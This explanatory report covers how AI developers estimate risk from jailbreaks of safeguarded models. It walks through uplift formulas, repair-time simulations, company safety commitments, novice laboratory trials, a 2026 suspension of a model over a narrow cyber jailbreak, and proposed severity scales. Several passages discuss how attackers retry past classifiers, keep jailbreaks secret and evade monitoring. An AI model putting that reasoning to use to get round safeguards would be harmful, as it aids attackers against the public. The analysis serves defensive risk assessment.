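Here a is the number of attempts per year and D is the expected damage from a successful one. The curve f(t) describes how long novices keep trying, and p(t) is the chance that someone who invests time t succeeds. The integral is the average chance of success per attempt. Experts estimate most of these inputs, with help from tests of what the model can do without safeguards.

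The developer calculates the risk without the assistant and with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift, the risk that the assistant adds. (The paper's printed formula for the risk without the assistant contains the success curve for an unguarded one, apparently by mistake.)

Safeguards enter the calculation as lost time. If a novice makes Q requests a day, r requests take r/Q days on an unguarded model. Evading the safeguards takes a further E(r) days, so the novice reaches the same chance of success later:

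p with safeguards, at time r/Q + E(r) = p without safeguards, at time r/Q

Suppose there are 20 attempts a year and safeguards triple the time that everything takes. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| How long the novice keeps trying | Share of novices | Chance of success without AI | With an unguarded model | With safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 50% | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
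| 90 days | 40% | 0.1% | 2% | 0.5% |
| 180 days | 10% | 0.5% | 5% | 1% |
| Average | | 0.09% | 1.55% | 0.30% |

A novice who spends 90 days on the safeguarded model makes as much progress as one who spends 30 days on the unguarded model. The unguarded model adds 0.292 successes a year (20 × 1.46%), and the safeguarded one adds 0.042. If each success killed 1,000 people, the expected deaths would be 292 a year with the unguarded model and 42 with the safeguarded one. Tripling the time removes 86% of the added risk because most novices give up before they get much useful help.

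When safeguards are very strong, this formula can make the assistant appear to reduce risk, because the formula assumes that novices keep struggling with the safeguards and never give up on the model. If the safeguards multiplied the time needed by ten, a novice with 180 days would get only 18 days' worth of help, and might be less likely to succeed than someone who never used AI, whose chance is 0.5%. A more cautious calculation would use the higher of the two chances, with or without AI.

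Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, and much of the evidence in their example is expert judgement. They still consider an uncertain model better than none. The model's main advantage over an attack success rate is that readers can see which assumption most affects the result and dispute it.

### A jailbreak released on a given day

The same model can estimate what happens if safeguards suddenly fail. Clymer and colleagues simulate this in four steps:

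1. Give each attempt a random starting date.
2. Choose a day on which a universal jailbreak becomes available to everyone. Until then, each novice's chance of success grows at the slower rate set by the safeguards.
3. From that day, let each novice continue from the progress they have already made, at the faster rate of an unguarded model.
4. Repeat the simulation many times and average the risk on each day.

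In the published example, risk rises after the jailbreak appears but takes three months to cross the developer's threshold, because even with full help a novice needs a long time to complete the project. The developer allows itself one month to improve the safeguards or restrict access, so it acts in time. Both periods are illustrative. They show how to compare how long a repair takes with how long an attack takes, but they are not evidence that a real company has three months.

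The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak does not change how many people try. A widely publicised jailbreak might well attract people who would not otherwise have tried. The developer's month begins only when it learns of the problem.

### How repair time changes the yearly total

How much a quick patch helps depends on how an attacker uses the model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 people a year begin a 100-day project, with start dates spread evenly over the year. Each has a 0.1% chance of success without AI and a 1.1% chance with all the help they need. A new public universal jailbreak appears six times a year, at equal intervals, and works for everyone until the developer patches it.

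The table shows the successes added per year under three assumptions about the help an attacker needs.

| Time to repair | Share of days with a working jailbreak | One day of help is enough | Every day of help counts equally | 20 days in a row are needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 1.6% | 1.0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| 5 days | 8.2% | 1.0 | 0.08 | 0 |
| 10 days | 16% | 1.0 | 0.16 | 0 |
| 30 days | 49% | 1.0 | 0.49 | 1.0 |
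| Never | 100% | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If every day of help counts equally, cutting the repair time from 10 days to 1 cuts the added risk by 90%. At 1,000 deaths per success, that would prevent about 150 expected deaths a year.

If an attacker needs 20 days in a row, repairing each jailbreak within 20 days removes all the added risk. But if one day is enough to extract a complete plan, faster repair does not reduce that risk in this example. A new jailbreak appears about every 61 days, so every 100-day project includes at least one day when a jailbreak works. The developer would have to make jailbreaks rarer instead.

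Clymer and colleagues accept that their approach does not work well for threats that need little interaction with the model, and they leave those for future research.

### What the developers promised in 2025

Anthropic and OpenAI both based their 2025 standards on the assumption that attackers need sustained help. In its May 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic expects non-experts to need dozens of queries over weeks or months. It acknowledges that someone might instead get a useful plan quickly and carry it out without the model. Anthropic says it has no confident view of how likely this is, and it provisionally left such threats out of its main analysis.

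This assumption explains the focus on universal jailbreaks. In a companion report, Anthropic says the protections are not meant to stop narrow jailbreaks or to hide single, commonly available facts. The company expected people to keep finding new jailbreaks, and planned to make them harder to find, detect those that appeared, and improve the safeguards in response.

Anthropic thought the most likely danger was a jailbreak that anyone can find with an internet search. It estimated that it could often fix one in 1 to 10 days, though attacks that exposed a fundamental weakness might take weeks or months. It expected highly effective public jailbreaks to be available on at most 10% to 20% of days. In the example above, if every day of help counts equally, the safeguards would then remove 80% to 90% of the added risk. The estimate of availability was a forecast made around the time of release,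 so it doesn't show how often such jailbreaks later appeared.

The company did test part of the repair process. It split about 16,000 prompts from earlier red teaming by date and trained a classifier on variations of the older half. The attack success rate on the newer half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and evaluating it one or two hours, though releasing it could take days. On one set of biology questions, the share of harmless prompts blocked also rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

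These results show that retraining can be fast. They are weaker evidence that it stops new methods, because both halves came from the same red-teaming programme and participants probably reused their own techniques.

OpenAI reasons similarly in its *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025). It expects an attacker to need weeks or months of persistent use and acknowledges that people may discover unknown universal jailbreaks after release. It judged the remaining risk acceptable because such jailbreaks would be hard to find, users who sought dangerous content might lose their accounts, and it expected its bounty and repair teams to catch public ones.

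Pre-release testing gave some support to each part of that argument. Over four rounds of testing and repair, AISI found seven universal attacks that also worked on early versions of the product, and OpenAI patched all seven. To test enforcement, OpenAI sent two days of red-team traffic through its usual process for suspicious accounts. The process flagged every active red teamer for human review, and staff banned the accounts.

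That is a good result for detection, but it doesn't show what happens after an attacker is banned. The attacker only has to spend the time and take the risk of getting another account, and Clymer and colleagues' separate test would measure both. OpenAI describes measures against people who return under new accounts but gives no figures for how well those measures work.

Unlike Clymer and colleagues, the two companies avoid numerical estimates of harm. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. That sets the scale of D, but not how often attacks would succeed. Anthropic argues that no one can yet make confident quantitative statements about this risk, so it interprets its own standard as requiring it to put significant obstacles in the most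 likely paths to harm. This is more honest than false precision, but it makes it harder for an outsider to say that the company has failed.

### What changed in Anthropic's 2026 policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. The version in force in May 2025 required red teaming to show that realistic attackers were highly unlikely to get dangerous information consistently. It also required the company to find and fix jailbreaks quickly enough that the system as a whole did not meaningfully help an attacker.

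Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic (2026) describes version 3.0, from February, as a comprehensive rewrite.

Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its 2025 protections against known chemical and biological weapons, including classifiers at least as robust as its first ones. It recommends that all developers make a strong case that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Safeguards should be difficult to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". This wording fits a long project, in which a jailbreak must keep working across many questions. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting.

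The standard is stricter for AI that could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Even a well-funded team should be unlikely to jailbreak such a model reliably. The reasoning about time is less reassuring here, because the team could pay skilled people to look for a new jailbreak whenever the company fixed one.

The goal for jailbreaks is much the same as in 2025, but the commitment is weaker. Earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to reducing its own models' risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Anthropic now says it can't commit to meeting the industry-wide standard on its own. In return, it promises regular reports on the overall risk from its models, which could give outsiders more to check than a general promise does.

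### Secret jailbreaks and weaker models

The first argument for a stricter standard is that the developer may never hear about some jailbreaks. Repair times of 1 to 10 days apply only after the developer discovers a jailbreak. Someone who finds a universal jailbreak and keeps it private could use it for a whole project, which is the case in the bottom row of the table on repair times.

Anthropic considers this unlikely, and even a jailbreak unknown to the public may leave traces in the company's records. Anthropic runs slower classifiers on stored conversations, and these can be more thorough than the ones that must respond in real time. In Clymer and colleagues' example, the developer also buys jailbreaks on black markets when they become cheap enough for a novice to afford.

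In principle, a longer project is more likely to be detected. If monitoring had an independent 1% chance of catching an attacker on each day of use, the attacker would have a 40% chance of lasting 90 days. With a 5% daily chance, that falls to 1%. However, the days are unlikely to be independent, because a monitor that misses a method on the first day may still fail to detect it on the ninetieth.

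Anthropic wants its internal red team to become better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined. That would make outsiders less likely to find a jailbreak the company has missed, though attackers could also use methods that bounty participants don't try.

A second argument for strictness concerns the whole market. An attacker who cannot jailbreak one model can try another, and universal jailbreaks are much harder to find for some companies' models than for others. Suppose one company's model would add 1.0 successful attacks a year if anyone could jailbreak it, and a poorly guarded rival already adds 0.8. If the same people would use either model, perfect safeguards on the first would prevent only 0.2 attacks a year.

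Anthropic used a related argument to explain why it stopped making some commitments alone. It said that if one developer paused to add protections while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections "would set the pace". This is a good reason to want common rules, but a weaker reason for any one company to relax its safeguards, because the most capable model may offer help that less capable models cannot.

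The estimate of added risk also depends on the baseline. If every company measures its model against the other models on the market, each can claim that a jailbreak of its own model would add little risk, even when the models together add a great deal. Anthropic avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2023. Clymer and colleagues compare a world with the assistant to one without it, so a developer using their method would have to say whether the world without it includes competitors' models.

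### Whether access to answers produces uplift

Studies of what people do with a model's help provide the strongest evidence against treating every universal jailbreak as a catastrophe. To test one jailbreak directly, Anthropic gave 24 people with science or engineering backgrounds but no biology experience up to 16 hours to write a plan for acquiring a dangerous virus. Eight had only the internet, eight had a model without safeguards, and eight had a safeguarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak.

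The group with the unguarded model wrote significantly better plans than the other two. The group with the jailbreak did about as well as the internet group, even though it had an extra day because of technical problems. This suggests that the jailbreak had damaged the model's answers. But with only eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and Anthropic cautions against assuming that other jailbreaks are equally poor.

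OpenAI tested novices on two biological threats with its safeguards in place. Each novice took an hour-long quiz on each threat, using ChatGPT agent for one quiz but not the other. For one threat, the average score was 50.5% with the agent and 44.7% without it. For the other, it was 36.9% with the agent and 37.8% without it. The study could rule out a large benefit from using the agent, but not a small one.

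A written plan still has to work in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of that step. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Participants worked for eight weeks without human guidance on five tasks that together model the production of a virus from a known genetic sequence.

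The models ran without safety classifiers, so participants did not have to get past them. The main measure was whether participants completed three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not significant.

| Measure | With AI | Internet only | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |
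| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (not significant) |
| Typical task, estimated from all five | | | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) |

A higher share of people with AI than without it reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, and those with AI completed the cell culture task about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong genetic sequences or recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

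The null result is weaker than it looks because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The interval for the main measure also includes the possibility that AI raises the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%. The trial therefore makes a very large benefit for novices unlikely, but it does not rule out a smaller one that would matter if many people tried.

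The trial could underestimate the danger for several reasons. Participants had only eight weeks and a four-hour introduction to using AI. The models date from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using the results as a worst-case estimate. The trial also excluded trained biologists, who can better spot wrong answers and ask useful follow-up questions. OpenAI lists help for such experts as a separate route to harm.

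Other features made the work easier than a real attack. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, split the work into separate tasks and simplified some of them. An attacker would have to equip a laboratory, get the materials and organize the work without being noticed, and then turn a virus into a weapon.

The trial also tested the kind of judgement that a numerical safety case depends on. In a companion survey, specialists and experienced forecasters predicted that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks, which means they expected AI to more than double the chance of success. Both forecasts were too high. A developer who had put them into Clymer and colleagues' formula would probably have overstated the risk from novices with mid-2025 models. The same method could understate the risk from novices with newer models,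 since no trial of this size has yet measured what novices can do with them in a laboratory.

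## How severe one jailbreak is, and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

Claude Fable 5, a leading model, was withdrawn from the market in June 2026 because of one reported jailbreak. The US government acted three days after the model's release, when developers and governments had no agreed way to rate a jailbreak's severity. The jailbreak concerned cyberattacks rather than weapons. Much of the dispute was about whether a narrow jailbreak is reason enough to withdraw a model.

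### From release to suspension and back

On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, went to a few partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity programme. Fable 5 went to the general public, with classifiers and other safeguards meant to block its most dangerous cyber abilities.

Before the release, Anthropic, the US government, AISI and private testers attacked Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. None found a universal jailbreak, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. "Thousands" is too vague to give a precise bound, and any bound would apply only to universal jailbreaks.

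At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, Anthropic received an export control directive that barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

The government let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day with a new classifier, which Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes.

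The law firm Greenberg Traurig's guide for companies, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the directive an escalation in the use of export controls on advanced AI. The directive was also poorly suited to this problem, because export controls separate users by nationality and a jailbreak works for anyone who has it. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a malicious US citizen could have kept using Fable 5.

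### What Amazon's researchers found

The directive followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Anthropic's models through its cloud service. How the report reached the government is less certain. Spokes Wiki's *US export-control ban on Anthropic models (June 2026)*, a secondhand summary of press coverage, says Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, reportedly raised it with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials.

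Most of the public detail about the finding comes from Anthropic. In its first statement, on June 12, the company said it had seen a demonstration of the technique that identified a few minor, already known software vulnerabilities. It said the government had given it only verbal evidence. In a June 30 post, Anthropic added that in one case the model had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability, which goes further than identifying the flaw.

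Anthropic then tested whether other models could do the same. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could identify the same vulnerabilities. All the models it tested (at least eight, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5) could produce the same exploit demonstration. If those results are right, weaker models would have given an attacker everything that the outputs in Amazon's report did.

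The comparison is weaker evidence about the technique. A technique demonstrated on easy flaws might also work on hard ones, and weaker models could find the easy flaws but not the hard ones. To find out, testers would have to apply the technique to flaws that only a model as capable as Mythos can find. Anthropic says that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it does not describe such a test.

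Besides universal and narrow harmful jailbreaks, Anthropic has a third category, minor jailbreaks. A minor jailbreak gets past the classifiers only for requests in the safety margin, which are probably harmless but which the company blocks as a precaution. Anthropic classed every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by 30 June as minor.

The vulnerabilities fit that group well. The exploit code fits less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development among the high-risk activities that Fable's classifiers are meant to block. Anthropic can answer that an exploit Haiku 4.5 could write is not dangerous. The label then depends on whether one classifies a jailbreak by the type of task it unlocks or by what an attacker gains.

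### The repair and the outside evidence

Anthropic says the new classifier blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few replies that get through may not contain enough detail to help an attacker. The detail in those replies matters because attackers can retry. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting past the classifier, an attacker who tried 69 times would have an even chance of getting through at least once.

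When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and Opus 4.8 was one of the models that could identify the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's own test. A user may therefore get much the same answer unless Opus 4.8's safeguards stop the request. That makes sense if the finding was harmless, but it also means the repair may have prevented little harm. The drawback is clearer, since Anthropic says the classifier flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* notes that users had already complained that the first release was too restrictive.

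Outside reviewers have published little about the jailbreak itself. Anthropic says that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were, in Anthropic's words, "extraordinarily strong". Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, a security practitioner's commentary, says that CAISI also verified the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post does not claim this.

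The same commentary mentions that Katie Moussouris, a security researcher, spoke on a podcast about her review of parts of Amazon's report. It appears to cite her in support of Anthropic's reading, but it gives none of her findings. It also mentions that a well-known jailbreaker who goes by Pliny the Liberator publicly claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5. Resilient Cyber calls this an "alleged" jailbreak and doesn't say how many requests it unlocked, so readers can't tell whether the method was narrow or universal.

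FAR.AI's leaderboard, published four weeks after Fable 5 returned, is better evidence on universal jailbreaks, because its search found none in the model. The press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), announced that the model "did not fail once", but this can refer only to universal jailbreaks, because the search dropped narrow methods early. A method like Amazon's would therefore not have appeared in the results.

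### Whether a narrow jailbreak justifies a suspension

According to Anthropic, the government's directive cited national security authorities but did not explain the concern in detail. Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims* quotes David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, who wrote that he hoped the company would fix "the safety issue" so that Fable could return to general release. The article adds that officials reportedly saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse in the meantime.

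When the controls ended, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. None of these remarks identifies the ability that worried officials or the level of risk at which they would act. A jailbreak of Fable's safeguards also doesn't fully explain why the order covered Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards to get past.

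Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak should not be grounds for recalling a commercial model. It argued that every safeguard in the industry has such weaknesses, so the same standard would stop nearly all new releases. Kaur's likelihood ratio supports part of this argument, because a kind of flaw that testers can find in almost any system is weak evidence against a particular one. Stronger evidence comes from what the jailbreak unlocks and how easily it does so.

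Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, published a proof in June 2026 that no finite set of safeguards can withstand every hostile prompt. Such a proof shows that a successful prompt exists, but not how much work it takes to find one. It is therefore an argument against suspending every model that has a jailbreak, but not against a rule based on how much work a jailbreak takes or how severe it is.

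The case for the government is that it had to act before it knew how severe the jailbreak was. Suppose a severe jailbreak would do 100 times as much damage as a suspension. Suspending the model is then worthwhile if there is more than a 1% chance that the jailbreak is severe. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also point out that a narrow jailbreak can be dangerous if it targets a high-risk field.

This reasoning supports a pause of a few days better than one of 18 days. Anthropic said on the first evening that other public models could find the same vulnerabilities, and officials could have had that claim checked fairly quickly. Sacks's remark suggests that they wanted the problem fixed as well as assessed. Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that it follows a transparent legal process grounded in technical facts. The two sides disagreed over the standard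 and procedure for using that power.

### How the severity scale works

A few days after the controls ended, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, on which it was working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. It has four axes:

- **Capability gain** is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools and information already available. A technique scores lower if many of its outputs are wrong and an expert has to pick out the good ones.
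- **Breadth** is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the technique works. It is zero if the technique works on only a single vulnerability.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little effort and skill with language models it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public method gets the full score. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted person has reported in confidence, gets zero.

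Capability gain and ease of weaponization concern different skills. A jailbreak might produce work that impresses an expert hacker but be very hard to use, or be easy to use but produce only beginner-level work.

The reviewers then work out the level in four steps:

1. Score the capability gain. If it is zero, stop and rate the jailbreak CJS-0, or informational.
2. Otherwise, score the other three axes and add up all four scores.
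3. Convert the sum into a provisional level, from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical).
4. Raise the level if the scores seem to understate the danger. Reviewers may never lower it.

The draft gives three example reasons to raise a jailbreak's level: a single output is severe enough by itself, the developer has no quick way to fix the weakness, or the jailbreak becomes much more dangerous when combined with another. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes two of Anthropic's sample ratings. A publicly shared prompt that switches off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4, and a simple database attack of the kind found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

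Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. Adding scores makes sense on such a scale, because adding logarithms is the same as multiplying the quantities themselves:

log(severity) = log(gain) + log(breadth) + log(ease) + log(availability)

This equation, which Anthropic does not give, makes the scale similar to the expected-harm calculations of Clymer and colleagues. The first two factors roughly describe the damage a jailbreak makes possible, and the last two describe how likely someone is to cause it soon. If each point stood for a threefold increase, a jailbreak with two more points than another would be nine times as severe.

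The match is only approximate. In a true product, a zero for any factor would make the whole result zero, but on Anthropic's scale only a zero for capability gain does this. This is sensible because a technique that works on only one vulnerability can still do great damage if that vulnerability is important enough.

### One output at two dates

Anthropic illustrates the scale with Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging tool. The flaw, which became public in December 2021, let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. In the example, someone jailbreaks a hypothetical model and gets it to find the flaw.

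If the technique worked only for Log4Shell, its breadth would be zero. Its capability gain would have been high in December 2021 if, as Anthropic assumes, no other tool or model could find the flaw then. The other two scores would depend on how hard the technique was to use and to find. Reviewers could then raise the level, because the draft lists a new, hard-to-find critical flaw in widely used software as a reason to do so.

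Every scanner detects Log4Shell today, so the same technique producing the same output would now have a capability gain of zero over existing tools. The reviewers would stop at the first step and rate it CJS-0.

Under this rule, the jailbreak in Amazon's report would have been CJS-0 if weaker models could produce everything in the report, because the capability gain would be zero. Reviewers would not have reached the second axis, so it would not have mattered whether the jailbreak was narrow or universal. An opponent could still argue that reviewers should score what the technique might do on harder targets, which would bring back the question Anthropic's tests left open.

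### Criticism of the scale

Anthropic wrote the first draft of a standard that would probably clear the company in the case that prompted the draft. It also chose the models for the comparison, ran the tests and reported the results. Amazon's researchers found the jailbreak, and Amazon's involvement is some check on this, but Amazon also sells the model.

Resilient Cyber argues that a scale maintained by the companies it applies to will lack credibility. It would prefer that an independent body maintain the scale, such as OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security and is developing its own scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The writer discloses that he is a founding member of that scoring project, so he also has an interest in the outcome.

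The Spanish security specialist Chema Alonso takes a more favourable view of the scale. His post on El lado del mal, *Anthropic Cyber Jailbreak Bug Bounty & Severity Framework (Para Fable o "Mythos")* (2026), points out that many papers on jailbreaks measure their impact only on sets of test prompts and blocked categories. He expects the scale to make the real impact of each technique easier to understand. The scale does account for what an attacker gains, which an attack success rate does not measure.

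The moving baseline of existing tools includes other AI models, but Anthropic's draft leaves it unclear whether jailbroken models count. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports that FAR.AI put the average cost of finding a universal cyber jailbreak for Grok 4.5 at $24. If a jailbroken Grok counts as an existing tool, one company's weak safeguards lower the severity of jailbreaks in other companies' models.

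The scale also leaves out where a model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak would be far more serious in a model that can change a company's live computer systems by itself than in a customer service chatbot. This is a known problem with CVSS, the standard 0-to-10 score for software vulnerabilities, on which Anthropic partly modelled its scale. A CVSS base score rates a flaw without considering whether anyone is exploiting it or what the affected system does. According to Resilient Cyber, the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced CVSS-based repair deadlines for federal agencies with a decision method that takes more of the context into account.

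A rating also doesn't determine what a government should do. Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations immediately for the most severe jailbreaks, but the draft sets no level at which officials should suspend a model. If officials had used the scale in June, they might have agreed with Anthropic on the rating and still disagreed about the suspension order.

### The Frontier Model Forum's version

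The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI, has since released version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds the framework strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft, though Tom's Hardware could not confirm that Anthropic had helped to write it. Like the draft, the framework covers only cybersecurity, as Kumari's *Explained* also reports.

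| | Anthropic's draft | Forum's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score for capability gain | 4: expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences | 3: about the same cyber abilities as the model without safeguards |
| Zero for breadth | Works on a single vulnerability | Works for one action or target, with no way to adapt it |
| Zero for discoverability | Months of specialist work, or a confidential report | Very high spending, privileged access or specialised infrastructure |
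| Effect of capability gain on the result | Zero ends the scoring | Sets both a floor and a ceiling |

The Forum scores each axis from 0 to 3. A technique gets a 3 for breadth if it works, without redesign, in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack. That is a much lower threshold than FAR.AI's 54 requests out of 72, so a jailbreak could get a 3 for breadth without being universal in FAR.AI's sense.

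Adding the scores can also hide the difference between broad and narrow jailbreaks. Imagine two techniques that both restore the model's full abilities (3 points) and that a novice can run automatically (3 points). One works across every category but is very hard to find, so it gets 3 for breadth and 0 for discoverability. The other works on one target but is public, so it gets 0 for breadth and 3 for discoverability. Both total 9 out of 12, although someone with the first can attempt far more.

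The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework before then. Neither Tom's Hardware nor Kumari reports that a government has adopted it.

### Why the scale may not fit biological weapons

Nobody has shown that these scales work for biological weapons, and several of their rules would need to change. Anthropic's first axis, which matters most, gives the most weight to help that speeds up experts, but the company's 2025 weapons safeguards were mainly meant to stop people with basic technical training from getting significant help. A jailbreak that got such people most of the way to a weapon might not help an expert at all, and it would then score low on that axis.

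Capability gain is also much harder to measure in biology than in cybersecurity, where Anthropic could give several models the same software and compare the flaws they found. Even the eight-week laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues was too small to rule out a modest benefit from AI, and a developer could not gather that much evidence in the days after someone reports a jailbreak.

The discoverability score could also be misleading for biological weapons. A technique that takes months of specialist work scores zero, which is reasonable if the main fear is that many criminals will copy it, but one well-funded group that has done the work may be enough for a biological attack. Breadth is a more useful measure here because, as Anthropic notes, a broad technique is more likely to cover every step of an attack that needs several.

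The moving baseline would be the hardest rule to carry over to biology. Anthropic's cyber scale uses whatever is available on the day of the rating as its baseline, while its biological risk assessment keeps the baseline fixed at 2023. Log4Shell became less dangerous after 2021 because defenders could scan for it and repair their software. If several models began to give the same instructions for making a virus, a jailbreak of one more would add little and score close to zero, but there would be no equivalent repair to protect people from the virus.
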